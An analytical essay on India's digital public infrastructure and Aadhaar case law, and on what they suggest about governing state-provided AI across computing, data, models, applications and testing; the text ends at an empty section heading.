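# What India's Digital Public Infrastructure Teaches About Governing State-Provided AI

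## What India built and what state-provided AI means

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services under public rules. India has been building these systems since 2009. It now has an identity number for nearly every resident, an instant payment network, a store of official documents, and a channel that lets people send their financial records from one institution to another. The Indian government offers this record as a guide for state-provided AI, meaning AI systems that a government builds, buys or funds and either offers to the public or uses to run a public service. Some researchers and activists who have studied the same systems draw the opposite lesson.

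The systems existed long before they were called digital public infrastructure. *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)* (Raghunath, 2026) traces them from a 2006 project to identify families below the poverty line, through the software layers that volunteer technologists promoted as the "India Stack", to the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where DPI became the official term. *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) quotes a longer definition from an Indian government task force, which requires the systems to be secure, use open standards, exchange data with one another (interoperability), and respect human rights. Read strictly, that definition rules out bad DPI, because a system that violated rights would not qualify. The looser sense is more useful for judging India's record because it leaves open whether a given system is fair or well run.

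Srinivasan and colleagues compare India's digital public infrastructure to a railway. The government lays the track, shared software serves as the signals, and companies and public agencies run the trains, which are the apps people use. India's approach falls between one in which private platforms own every layer and one in which the government builds everything, including the apps.

### The four systems

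Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body, issues to residents after recording their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It lets other organisations check that people are who they claim to be. Holding a number confers no benefit and does not prove citizenship. UIDAI had issued more than 1.45 billion numbers by July 2026, according to the government factsheet *Empowering Governance through Digital Infrastructure* (PIB, 2026). About 1.34 billion were live in February 2026, according to *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (PIB, 2026). More than 600 organisations use the system for around 100 million checks a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million, its chairman said in *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (IANS, 2026).

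The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts within seconds. A customer installs an app from a bank or a private technology company, links a bank account and gets a short payment ID that stands in for the account number. To pay a shopkeeper, the customer scans a code and enters an amount and a PIN. A central switch passes the instruction to the customer's bank, which debits the customer's account, and to the shopkeeper's bank, which credits the shopkeeper's. The customer and shopkeeper can use different banks and different apps. The central bank and a group of commercial banks set up the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit company that runs the switch and writes the rules for joining it.

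UPI launched in 2016. In November 2026 it carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees, or about 824 million payments a day, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Most payments are small. They averaged 1,297 rupees in the first half of the year, when UPI accounted for 86.7% of payments by number and 9.6% by value, according to central bank data in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

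DigiLocker, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs, is an online wallet for official documents. A university can issue a certificate, or a transport office a driving licence, straight into the user's account, and the user can then share it with an employer or a bank. The Digital India Corporation, the ministry's implementing company, explains that under rules the government notified in 2017, a document issued this way has the same standing as the paper original. IANS's *DigiLocker reaches more than 72.43 crore registered users* (2026) reports 724 million users but only about 729 million document accesses over three years, roughly one per registered user, so many accounts must be nearly idle.

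Account aggregators are licensed companies that, with the customer's consent, carry financial records such as bank statements from the institution that holds them to another, usually a lender. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, created the category in 2016 and has registered seventeen firms, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*. Sahamati, the industry's self-regulatory body, reports in *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026) that customers had linked more than 310 million accounts by September 2026 and that the network had fulfilled 500 million consents. It also credits the network with "enabling" 3.82 trillion rupees of loans in the last financial year, 8.4% of lending to individuals and small businesses. That figure covers loans for which data passed through an aggregator, including any that borrowers would have got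 anyway.

### What happens at a ration shop

The poorest Indians encounter these technologies through the ration system, officially the Public Distribution System, which supplies grain to eligible households through licensed shops. The central government pays for the grain, while state governments decide which households qualify and run the distribution, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. A 2013 law entitles up to 75% of the rural population and 50% of the urban population to rations. The poorest households can claim 35 kilograms a month whatever their size, according to a ministerial answer to the Parliament of India; other eligible households get five kilograms per person. Recipients used to pay a low fixed price, but the central government now charges nothing for the grain.

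The system covers about 800 million people on 205 million ration cards. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, which describes a parliamentary report of July 2026, says that nearly all of the 551,000 shops have an electronic device for recording sales. It also says that officials have linked 99.3% of beneficiaries' records to an Aadhaar number, which administrators call seeding. The remaining 0.7% amounts to more than five million people.

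A typical purchase runs like this:

1. The shopkeeper types the household's ration card number into the device, which brings up the names of its members from the state's database.
2. The woman who has come to collect the grain picks out her name and presses a finger to the scanner.
3. The device encrypts the fingerprint and sends it to UIDAI together with her Aadhaar number.
4. UIDAI's computers find the one record stored under that number, compare the new print with the old one, and return a yes or a no. They do not search the whole database for a match, and her stored fingerprints never go to the shop.
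5. After a yes, the device shows the household's monthly quota, the shopkeeper weighs out the grain, and the device records the sale.

More than 98% of ration transactions now go through a biometric or Aadhaar check of this kind, according to *SARTHAK-PDS (2026)*, from the Indian policy institute IMPRI. A check can fail because the person at the counter is an impostor, but also because of worn fingertips, a dirty scanner or a number mistyped into the ration database years ago. What happens after a failed check depends on the fallback. In October 2026 the food department of Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, told shops to accept a one-time password or a nominated person when the fingerprint fails, according to the Hindi-language news site CGKhabar (2026).

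The fingerprint check only confirms identity. State officials decided earlier whether the household was poor enough to qualify for rations, when they put it on the list or left it off. A family can lose its grain at either stage. Denying a benefit to someone entitled to it is an *exclusion error*, and granting one to someone who is not entitled is an *inclusion error*. Aadhaar is designed to prevent one kind of inclusion error, in which one person collects in another's name. AI can also be used at the earlier stage, when officials decide who belongs on the list, and errors there are much harder to see from the shop counter.

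### Three kinds of state-provided AI

"Government AI" covers products with very little in common, so it helps to separate them by what the public gets.

Some governments offer a *model or computing service* for others to build on. Under its IndiaAI Mission, India rents GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to startups at low rates. In February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said the stock was 38,000 GPUs, with 24,000 more to come within six months (PMINDIA, *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*). The state also runs Bhashini, a platform that translates between Indian languages. Developers who find these services poor can usually go elsewhere, and the main risk is to public money.

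An *assistant* helps people use a public service, and the ration system is about to get one. In May 2026 the cabinet described a five-year modernisation scheme costing 255.3 billion rupees. PIB's briefing, *SARTHAK-PDS Scheme* (2026), lists an AI module called ASHA that will take complaints and questions in several languages by phone, WhatsApp and chatbot, with capacity for 300,000 interactions a day. If ASHA gives bad advice, someone may make a wasted trip or miss a deadline. They would still be legally entitled to the grain, but that entitlement may be of little practical use if nobody explains it properly.

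*Software that helps decide entitlements* carries the highest stakes. The same briefing lists NIRMAL, an "AI-driven real-time" registry of ration beneficiaries with live links to other ministries' data. It could show that a household has bought a car or that a member has died, and flag the card for removal. It could also mix up the records of two people who share a name. Simpler tools already help decide who gets rations. Punjab announced a million new ration cards in November 2026 after receiving 1.9 million applications, and its chief minister said officials had chosen families using digital data, scoring criteria and door-to-door checks (IANS, *Punjab CM launches Smart Ration Card Scheme for 10 lakh beneficiaries*, 2026). A points formula can raise most of the same problems without machine learning, because someone has to pick the criteria, the data contain mistakes, and a family that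 falls just short wants to know why.

Some systems do not fit neatly into these categories. The briefing's remaining module, SAKSHAM, tracks grain lorries and forecasts demand, so it helps run a public service without advising or judging anyone. An assistant can also move towards deciding entitlements, for instance if it closes complaints by itself. The categories are still useful because safeguards that would be excessive for a translation service may be the minimum for a beneficiary registry.

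### Public AI and sovereign AI

Two other terms are often confused in speeches about national AI. *Public AI* is AI that is publicly accessible, answerable to the public and run for public purposes, whoever wrote the code. *Sovereign AI* is AI that a country can build, run and control without a foreign supplier's permission.

An AI system can be public or sovereign without being both. Suppose a health ministry runs a free advice service, publishes its error rates and answers to parliament for it, but rents the underlying model from a frontier lab, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains the most capable models. The service is public, but it would stop if the lab or its government cut off access. If an Indian company instead trains a model on subsidised Indian chips, keeps the details secret and sells it to banks, the model is sovereign, but the public has no more say over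 it than over any other commercial product. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, falls between these cases. A ministry that downloads one from abroad can keep running it without permission, but may not be able to build its successor.

In his summit keynote, published by PMINDIA as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Modi listed national sovereignty, which he described as data belonging to those who generate it, among five principles for AI. He also urged countries to share their code and develop AI as a "Global Common Good". These aims are compatible up to a point. But a government that spends its budget on a home-grown model for the sake of independence has less left for making any model accessible and accountable, so a country can have sovereign AI that is not accessible or accountable to the public.

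### The claim from the 2026 summit

The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. Modi made his fullest case for India's model that week in an interview with the news agency ANI. PMINDIA published the transcript as *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*. In it, Modi said that India's DPI "offers crucial and practical lessons for the Global South" and attributed its success to "a few replicable principles". The two he named were building the systems as "a public good, not a proprietary platform", so that others could innovate on a common base, and designing them "for scale and inclusion from day one". He added that AI layered on top can improve welfare targeting and strengthen fraud detection. At the summit's plenary session, he said that India was sharing its DPI with the world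 and that "AI too must follow this path".

Biometric Update's *Will India’s success with population-scale digital infrastructure translate to AI* reported that French President Emmanuel Macron called the Indian model "truly revolutionary" at the summit and praised AI services that run on India's open systems "at near zero cost".

There are two claims here, and one could be true without the other. The first is the historical claim that India's DPI succeeded because it was open and inclusive. Parts of this are easy to check. Modi wrote after the summit, in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on narendramodi.in, that India's digital infrastructure "reaches everyone, leaving none behind". According to the government's own factsheet, UPI has about 555 million individual users, which is a very large number but only around two-fifths of India's 1.4 billion people, including children.

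The other claim, that the lessons transfer to AI, needs its own argument. An Aadhaar check compares a fingerprint with a stored record, and a UPI payment either arrives or doesn't. A language model composes a new answer to each question, often with no record that would show whether the answer is right. Openness and scale might still be the right principles for such a system, but their success in payments is fairly weak evidence of that. Princeton University's *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in India*, a research project outline, observes that many of the benefits claimed for DPI, and increasingly for DPI combined with AI, "have not been rigorously examined or tested".

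Critics also dispute the historical claim. *The State and Software Capital* (Phenomenal World, 2025) argues that Aadhaar was voluntary in name but compulsory in practice, because welfare agencies stopped offering other ways to collect benefits, and that its use kept spreading despite Supreme Court orders in 2013, 2014 and 2015 affirming that it was voluntary. Technical failures then cut some people off from food. Meanwhile, the state paid for and promoted platforms that private firms used to find customers, and NPCI came to both operate and partly regulate UPI while remaining outside India's freedom-of-information law. Raghunath records earlier objections from civil society groups, who feared surveillance and thought it reckless to tie poor families' food to a system that depended on patchy internet connections. For these critics, the lesson for AI is that a government can make a technology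 universal before anyone has shown that it works for the people who most depend on it.

The two sides mostly agree on the scale of what India built but disagree about what produced it. UIDAI's chairman attributes the growth in Aadhaar checks to convenience and trust, which is plausible for someone opening a bank account from home. UPI's popularity is harder to explain by compulsion, since people can still pay in cash, although Phenomenal World points out that the government gave digital payments a violent push in November 2016, when it withdrew 86% of the country's currency by value overnight. Convenience is the weakest explanation at ration shops, where a fingerprint scan counts toward the daily total whether the customer likes the system or has no other way to get the grain.

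## Choosing which parts of AI the state should provide

A government can provide one part of AI without providing the others. It could pay for at least five: chips and computing time, data, trained models, the applications people use, and testing to show whether any of it works. UPI, India's payment system, has only one switch and one rulebook. This difference complicates the common hope, expressed in Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*, that AI can repeat UPI's success. Futurepolis' *So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI* divides public AI into a similar list and finds no straightforward historical parallel for the whole.

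### What made identity and payments suitable

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can practically be shut out. UPI doesn't quite qualify, because NPCI sets the terms for joining. There are still practical reasons for the state to provide a payment network. Each person who joins makes the network more useful, so several incompatible networks would serve people worse than one. A company that owned the only network could overcharge or exclude its rivals. Once the network is running, an extra payment costs very little. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Modi said that India had built its systems "at a very low cost", according to The Sunday Guardian's *Decoding digital public infrastructure for India's future*.

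Low cost is the hardest feature of India's digital infrastructure to repeat with AI. A technical standard is mostly a document and some software, which a second country can adopt cheaply. More than twenty countries use MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in Bangalore, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Digital Infrastructure Is Going Global*. They still have to enrol their populations, which is slow, but they don't have to design the software. Training a single large language model can cost $300 million to $400 million, as Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues reported in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). The model then goes out of date, so a government that wants a current one has to keep paying. The comparison with a technical standard partly holds for open-weight models, which a government can copy cheaply, but running the copy still costs money because every answer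 uses computing time on expensive chips.

The two technologies also fail differently. A fingerprint check can accept an impostor or reject the right person, and testers can count both errors. Suppose a woman asks ASHA, the ration system's planned assistant, how to add her newborn to the family's card. ASHA might name the wrong office, describe last year's rule, invent a fee, or mishear her dialect and answer a different question. Nobody could list all the possible failures in advance. Stinckwich and colleagues argue more generally that people cannot tell from source code alone how an AI system will behave, and that most harm arises where people deploy a system, long after its developers release it.

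A yes-or-no output can still be hard to test. Fingerprint scanners and software that flags ration cards for removal both give a yes or a no. Testing a scanner requires only a group of people whose identities are already known, but testing a flag requires someone to visit the household and find out whether it is too well off to qualify.

The remaining difference is that UPI's shared rules let banks and apps compete for the same customers. If all public services ran on a single state model, they would share its mistakes. A model that handled Santali poorly would give Santali speakers poor advice on health, rations and pensions at once. Leaving models entirely to the market is also risky. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* names three frontier labs as the dominant suppliers and argues that control of the underlying infrastructure will determine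 whether a few large companies or new entrants build the applications.

The closest thing in AI to the UPI rulebook is a common interface, a fixed format in which any application can send a request to any model. It lets a ministry replace a bad model without rewriting its application. The ministry still has to test each replacement, because two models may answer the same question differently, whereas a 500-rupee payment is credited as 500 rupees at any bank.

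### Whether the institutions carry over

A government might have learned something from DPI about governing AI even if the two technologies have little in common. Tharran (2026) tests that idea in *From Digital Public Infrastructure to AI Governance* by comparing India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The study uses a most-different-systems design, in which a researcher picks countries that differ in most respects and looks for the few factors that could explain what they have in common. It traces six mechanisms by which experience with DPI might produce the capacity to govern AI, and splits that capacity into seven parts: regulation, enforcement, technical skill, coordination, accountability, data governance and computing.

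Tharran weighs three hypotheses. *Direct institutional transfer* means that the strengths behind DPI also help a state govern AI. *Technological discontinuity* means that AI is too different for the experience to help. *Conditional adaptation* means that the experience helps where certain other institutions are present. Tharran concludes that the evidence favours conditional adaptation. The capacity behind DPI carries over only in part, and only where a country also has independent regulators, enforceable data-protection law and ways of holding officials to account, which DPI programmes do not create by themselves.

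One country with extensive DPI and weak AI oversight is enough to refute the claim that transfer is automatic, and one clear case of useful experience is enough to refute the claim that it never happens. Conditional adaptation needs more evidence, because with six mechanisms, seven kinds of capacity and only four countries, several explanations will fit the record about equally well. For example, national income or the general quality of the civil service could produce what looks like the effect of an independent regulator. Conditional adaptation is also the easiest hypothesis to confirm, since almost any mixed record fits it unless the researcher specifies the conditions beforehand.

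Tharran offers a framework specifying when transfer should and should not occur, which other researchers could test on new cases. Critics might start with a country that has strong regulators and data law but little DPI. If it governed AI as well as countries with extensive DPI, the regulators would explain the result and DPI experience would add little. Even without that test, a government deciding what to provide can use the weaker conclusion that a successful payment system is poor evidence that the same state can oversee AI.

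### Computing and data

In *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, a white paper for India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, Jain (2025) argues that a handful of global firms and large cities hold most of the computing power, datasets and models, and that India should treat these as shared resources. The office publishes the white paper series to inform discussion and does not adopt its views as formal policy.

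Jain describes "DPI for AI" as a set of separate shared components rather than a single platform. The first would be directories of existing resources, common ways of describing datasets, and standard procedures for requesting access. Exchanges for personal data and computing time would come later, as institutions became able to run them. Jain warns against presenting the approach as a cure-all and notes that a badly designed access system could become a bottleneck for small institutions.

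The early components look a lot like UPI because they are cheap to copy and improve as more people use them. The later ones don't. Any number of developers can use the same recording of spoken Marathi, but chip time used by one startup is unavailable to everyone else. The white paper blurs this difference by describing data, computing and models alike as potential "digital public goods".

Unlike a payment rail, public computing therefore has to be rationed, and somebody has to decide who gets to use it. The main argument for providing it is access. Jain reports that India holds nearly 20% of the world's data but only 3% of its data-centre capacity, and that the government's chips rent for under 100 rupees an hour, less than half the global rate. ThePrint's *The next great AI breakthrough isn’t a model* (2026), a World Economic Forum article, suggests linking many providers' machines so that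 users can share them without one body controlling everything. That would spread control, but access would still have to be rationed. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend giving priority to public-interest uses, publishing the eligibility rules and having independent reviewers check the decisions. Without safeguards like these, a cheap-computing scheme can easily become a subsidy for companies that would have rented the chips anyway.

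The analogy with DPI works best for data, at least data that isn't about identifiable people. A company can earn money from a good Hindi speech tool, but it has much less reason to record a language whose speakers are few and poor. Once someone has made the recordings, every developer can use them. The World Economic Forum article cites the African Next Voices project, which recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages across Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. India's Bhashini does similar work. According to Jain, the national repository AIKosh held 5,722 datasets by December 2025, though that count doesn't show how many are used.

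Records about people raise different problems. *Recovering the 'Public' in India's Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (Gurumurthy, Chami and Sanjay, 2025), a policy brief from the research group IT for Change, argues that India's data exchanges let private companies collect most of the gains from information that the public supplies. One of its cases is Agri Stack, which links a farmer's ID to land, insurance and weather data. The brief reports that the agriculture ministry signed more than ten agreements with private entities for the system, which had no data governance policy, and that there was a "glaring lack of consultation" with farmers. Its other case is the national digital health system, where companies can apply to test products on health data and no rule restricts the reuse of anonymised records.

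The brief provides stronger evidence of missing rules than of profits. For example, the people Gurumurthy and colleagues interviewed only predict that linked health records will become very profitable for private providers. The prediction is reasonable, and AI makes the concern more pressing. A company that trains a model on a public dataset can keep benefiting from it after losing access, because the model retains much of what it learned. A state needs to settle what the public gets in return before it opens its data.

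### Models

Supporters of a state-built model usually argue for it on grounds of independence. Switzerland is the most attractive example. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) describes how Swiss universities, funders and supercomputing centres built the Apertus model on data licensed for the purpose. They used existing public computers, so a country without such machines should expect to pay more.

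New America's *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical* takes the opposite view, calling the case for publicly funded national models weak and "increasingly unnecessary". It argues that open models often trail the best ones by only months and are good enough for most public-interest work, so governments would do better to adapt them to local conditions.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian engineering university IIT Madras, goes further and proposes that public agencies begin with the task. An agency would first ask whether a rule or a form would do the job without AI. If not, it would write down the performance it needs, with a safety margin, and its limits on power, bandwidth and money. It would then try candidate models, starting with the smallest, and stop at the first that passes. The paper's example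 is a farm advice service that uses no large model, though many developers would choose one. A simple decision tree diagnoses a crop disease from soil data, and a small language model explains the result in Tamil.

They think India needs shared datasets, tests and interfaces that many smaller models can use, and that it "does not need a single sovereign supermodel". They also want a ceiling on the total resources each programme uses, since people tend to ask for more answers when answers become cheaper.

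This fits the economics of DPI much better than a national model does. However, the paper is an argument and reports no experiment on an Indian public service. It also concedes that many good small models come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, so the gains still depend on somebody building the large one. Choosing "the smallest model that passes" also depends on what the test covers. If the test leaves out a dialect, the chosen model may well be unable to handle it, and the safety margin won't help because it applies only to abilities the test measures.

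Publishing a model's parameters does not determine who benefits from it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, keeps a register of open technologies that meet nine requirements, including an open licence, compliance with privacy law and design that avoids harm. The register held 241 entries at the start of 2026. According to Stinckwich and colleagues, no AI system had won full recognition, partly because developers often cannot release their training data or show where it came from. A hospital may also be legally free to use an open model but lack the chips, local data and staff to run it.

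The Asian Development Bank commissioned the study from the United Nations University. The study combined a document review, a 25-person workshop, interviews with 21 experts and an online survey of 37 more. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, partly on referrals from the bank and a UN technology office, and interviewed them in English. Of 20 interviewees, nine said AI needs its own definition of a digital public good, four said it does not, and seven wanted to amend the existing definition.

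In the survey, respondents scored ten possible attributes of such a system from one to five. "Freely accessible" scored highest at 4.70 and "free of charge" lowest at 4.03, although respondents from countries less ready for AI cared more about price. People who rated open-source release highly tended to rate public benefit lower, which the researchers interpreted as a tension between the two. That seems like a lot to conclude from 37 people, especially since ten attributes make 45 pairs and some will correlate by chance. The survey also records only what specialists value, so it can't show whether open systems help the public. The empty AI section of the register is stronger evidence that openness and public benefit are hard to secure together.

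### Applications and testing

Optimism about combining AI with DPI is mostly about applications. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical nurse at a rural clinic who confirms a child's identity in seconds, retrieves the medical records with consent, and gets step-by-step guidance from an AI assistant in her own language. Its evidence of benefit includes a randomised evaluation in Brazil, where students improved after an AI essay grader gave them immediate feedback. That result is a good reason to try essay graders, but it doesn't show that identity and payment systems make such tools work.

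In *DPI*, its reply to the white paper, the Indian digital rights organisation SFLC.in starts with the people existing systems have failed. Aadhaar was supposed to help people without identity documents, but a large share of people enrolled using ration cards, voter cards and other papers from the systems it was meant to fix. Its designers consulted industry far more than the public, and most layers of India's DPI remain closed-source. SFLC.in asks what the government plans to do if AI amplifies the exclusion these systems already cause. It wants officials to establish what problems people have, and whether AI can solve them, before adding AI.

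Much of this evidence comes from press reports, so it can't show how often Aadhaar fails. But the point about old documents applies directly to AI, because a system that learns from or consults a faulty ration list will repeat the list's errors, probably faster than a clerk would. In *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from cases in Estonia, Singapore, India and the UK that weak digital foundations limit whatever a government builds on them.

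The state cannot hand over every application to outside providers. Only a public authority can decide who is legally entitled to grain, so it must be responsible for the software that helps it decide, whoever wrote it. But charities and companies could offer competing assistants for advice if the government published its eligibility rules and office details in machine-readable form. A user who got poor answers from one assistant could then try another. This would be closer to the UPI arrangement than a single official chatbot would be.

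Competition of this kind helps only if someone can tell good assistants from bad ones, and the case for the state providing the tests is unusually strong. A set of realistic questions in Bhojpuri about rations, with answers checked by officials, would be useful to every department and supplier. No single supplier has much reason to pay for it, and still less to publish a poor score. Ravindran and colleagues, drawing on work by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, say that DPI has made records machine-readable and let software act on them, but that India has not yet built the means to verify what AI does with them. Stinckwich and colleagues likewise treat local testing ability as a precondition for adoption. They recommend national or regional evaluation centres and training for the officials who buy AI systems.

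A ministry could end up evaluating its own work, so an evaluation centre needs enough independence to fail a flagship government product. Tharran's point about regulators applies here too. The centre also has to keep some of its test questions secret, because a model trained on the answers will appear better than it is.

The table sets out the argument for each layer, with the risk that most deserves attention before a government commits money.

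| Layer | Case for public provision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | Universities and small firms get access they could not otherwise afford | Scarce hours go to firms that would have paid anyway, while the chips age |
| Data | One collection serves every developer, including in languages that companies neglect | Private firms take the gains from personal records |
| Models | The state can cover needs that no supplier meets and keep a service running if a supplier withdraws | Training costs recur, and every service shares one model's mistakes |
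| Applications | Public authorities must answer for decisions about legal entitlements | Faulty records and wrong answers cost people their benefits |
| Testing | Shared tests help every buyer, and suppliers have little reason to publish poor results | The government judges its own products too kindly |

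## Writing a legal mandate that can survive judicial review

UIDAI issued its first Aadhaar numbers in 2010, but Parliament did not pass a law to govern them until March 2016. Until then, the programme rested on a January 2009 government notification which, as one Supreme Court judge later pointed out, did not authorise anyone to collect biometric data. A government that launches an AI service as a pilot and leaves the legislation for later similarly risks acting without legal authority.

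### A billion people before a final ruling

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, asked the Supreme Court in 2012 to scrap the Aadhaar project. Another twenty-nine petitions joined his, according to *Questions of Fact* (2018), a study from the French think tank Ifri. UIDAI kept enrolling people throughout the case. The table shows the progress of the case beside the count of Aadhaar numbers. Most of the figures come from ministers, as recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Aadhar and NPR* (2012), Millennium Post's *67% residents covered, 81.78 cr Aadhaar numbers* (2015), an answer to the Parliament of India and a report by Firstpost. The attorney general gave the Court the October 2015 figure, as SFLC.in reported.

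| Date | Stage of the case | Aadhaar numbers issued |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | No petition yet | 0.8 million |
| March 2012 | Year of the first petition | 136.9 million |
| April 2015 | Four months before the Court limits Aadhaar to a few schemes | 817.8 million |
| October 2015 | The Court extends the list to six schemes | 920 million |
| November 2016 | Eight months after the statute | 1,078.3 million |
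| June 2018 | Three months before the final judgment | 1,214.6 million |

The Court restricted the use of Aadhaar in the meantime, but it let enrolment continue. In September 2013 it ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number, and two weeks later it refused to relax the order for subsidised welfare schemes, as Bharadwaj records. World Privacy Forum's *India's Supreme Court issues interim orders in national biometric ID card case* reports that in August 2015 the Court told the government to publicise that Aadhaar was voluntary. The Court also limited its use to rations and cooking gas that month, then added four more schemes in October, including pensions, rural public works and basic bank accounts for the poor.

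Officials knew about these limits. The Cabinet Secretariat sent the October order to departments within five weeks, in *Adherence of the interim orders of Hon'ble Supreme Court* (2015). The Caravan's *Ten Things For Which Aadhaar Was Made Mandatory* lists ten uses that became compulsory even after an order called the scheme "purely voluntary".

The government's own defence caused some of the delay. It argued in 2015 that the constitution contained no right to privacy, so Aadhaar could not violate one. Three judges sent that question to a larger bench, which took two years to answer it. The government also used the programme's size as an argument, and the attorney general opened the October 2015 hearing by telling the judges how many people already had an Aadhaar number.

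### The 2017 privacy ruling and its test

In *Puttaswamy*, decided on 24 August 2017, nine judges held unanimously that the constitution protects privacy (Tomlinson 2017, *Case Law, India*). The right has limits, and the ruling set out what a government must show before intruding on privacy. At its core, the test requires a law, a legitimate state aim, and proportionality between the aim and the means (The Wire). One of the nine, Justice Kaul, added procedural guarantees against abuse (Legalfly).

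Proportionality was the vaguest of these requirements. A five-judge bench broke it into stages a year later in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the judgment on Aadhaar itself. Taken together, the two rulings ask the following questions:

- **Legality:** Does a law authorise the intrusion? An official circular does not count as one, and neither does a contract.
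- **Legitimate aim:** Is the government pursuing a purpose that could justify limiting a right?
- **Suitability:** Does the measure actually help to achieve that purpose?
- **Necessity:** Is there a less restrictive alternative that would work equally well?
- **Balance:** Is the harm to the person out of proportion to what the measure achieves?
- **Safeguards:** What prevents officials from abusing the power?

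Most disputes are about necessity. The words "equally well" let governments reject almost any alternative as slightly less effective. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the government has to produce evidence that the alternatives fall short, and the judges in the Aadhaar case disagreed about whether it does.

### What the 2018 judgment upheld

After 38 days of hearings, the Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one on 26 September 2018. Justice Sikri wrote for three judges, Justice Bhushan agreed with most of the result in a separate opinion, and Justice Chandrachud dissented.

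The majority accepted that Aadhaar was compulsory in practice for anyone who needed welfare, since section 7 of the Act lets the government demand it for benefits paid from central funds. It found the legality requirement met because Parliament had by then passed the Act. It also found that getting subsidies to the right people was a legitimate aim and that checking identity helped achieve it.

On necessity, the majority reasoned from past fraud that no less intrusive alternative would work. Chandrachud replied that the state had not shown this, and his objection seems logically right. Fraud under the old system shows that the system was weak, but not that smart cards or better local records would have failed too.

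At the balancing stage, the majority weighed a poor person's right to privacy against the same person's right to food, and found the intrusion on privacy minimal. This framing favours the government because it assumes that the person would lose the food without the fingerprint check, yet many recipients were already collecting grain with ration cards.

The discussion of people whom the technology wrongly turned away rests on a similar assumption. UIDAI claimed that its biometric checks were 99.76% accurate. The petitioners answered that even a 0.232% failure rate was alarming in a population of 1.1 billion, where it would affect about 2.5 million people. The Supreme Court of India replied that shelving Aadhaar would make the other 99.76% suffer, though they could have kept receiving benefits by using another form of identification. The majority's better point was that not every failed check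 involves welfare. It also said that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it over a failed scan, and that the regulations should provide another way to prove identity.

That was not enough for Chandrachud, who cited the government's own Economic Survey and independent research on exclusion. The official summary of his dissent reads, "Constitutional guarantees cannot be subject to the vicissitudes of technology." Bhushan thought there was no evidence that more people were failing to get their benefits than before. The judges disagreed partly about facts that nobody had measured properly, and courts are poorly suited to measuring such facts for the first time.

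### What it struck down

The government lost a good deal outside welfare. Section 57, as quoted by BloombergQuint, had let companies use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity "for any purpose", under either a law or a contract. The majority struck down the part that let companies and individuals rely on contracts, because a contract is not a law and so did not meet the legality requirement. The judges also feared that companies would exploit people's biometric and personal details commercially.

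The telecoms department's order to link every mobile number to Aadhaar was struck down for a similar reason, because it was only a circular. Compulsory linking of bank accounts did have a legal basis, but the majority found it disproportionate to freeze the account of anyone who failed to comply. The majority also stopped schools from requiring Aadhaar for admission, barred examination bodies from making it mandatory, and cut how long UIDAI could keep records of identity checks from more than five years to six months. An order from a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, was no longer enough to release someone's data on national security grounds.

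In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar authentication for subsidised rations but struck down the requirement to link Aadhaar to mobile numbers. A ministry deploying AI therefore needs to justify each use of a model or database, and can't rely on a general finding that it is lawful.

### The money bill dispute

The way Parliament passed the Act nearly mattered more than its contents. The government introduced it as a money bill, a category for taxation and public spending that the lower house can pass alone. The upper house can only suggest changes. In March 2016 it suggested five, including the deletion of what became section 57. The lower house rejected all five that day, and two and a half years later the Court struck down much of section 57.

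The majority accepted the Act's classification as a money bill because section 7, which it considered the heart of the Act, concerns benefits paid from central funds. Chandrachud pointed out that the constitution reserves this category for bills containing only financial provisions. The Aadhaar Act also created an authority, set rules for collecting data, defined crimes and allowed uses unconnected with welfare. On this view, the whole Act was void, however good its safeguards.

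In November 2019 another five-judge bench doubted the Aadhaar majority's reasoning on money bills and referred the issue to a larger bench. In January 2021 the Court refused by four to one to review the Aadhaar judgment, with Chandrachud again dissenting. A government drafting an AI law is better off using the ordinary procedure, because defending a shortcut in court can take longer than a debate in the second chamber, and legislators may catch a clause during that debate that judges would later remove.

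### What a court can undo after nine years

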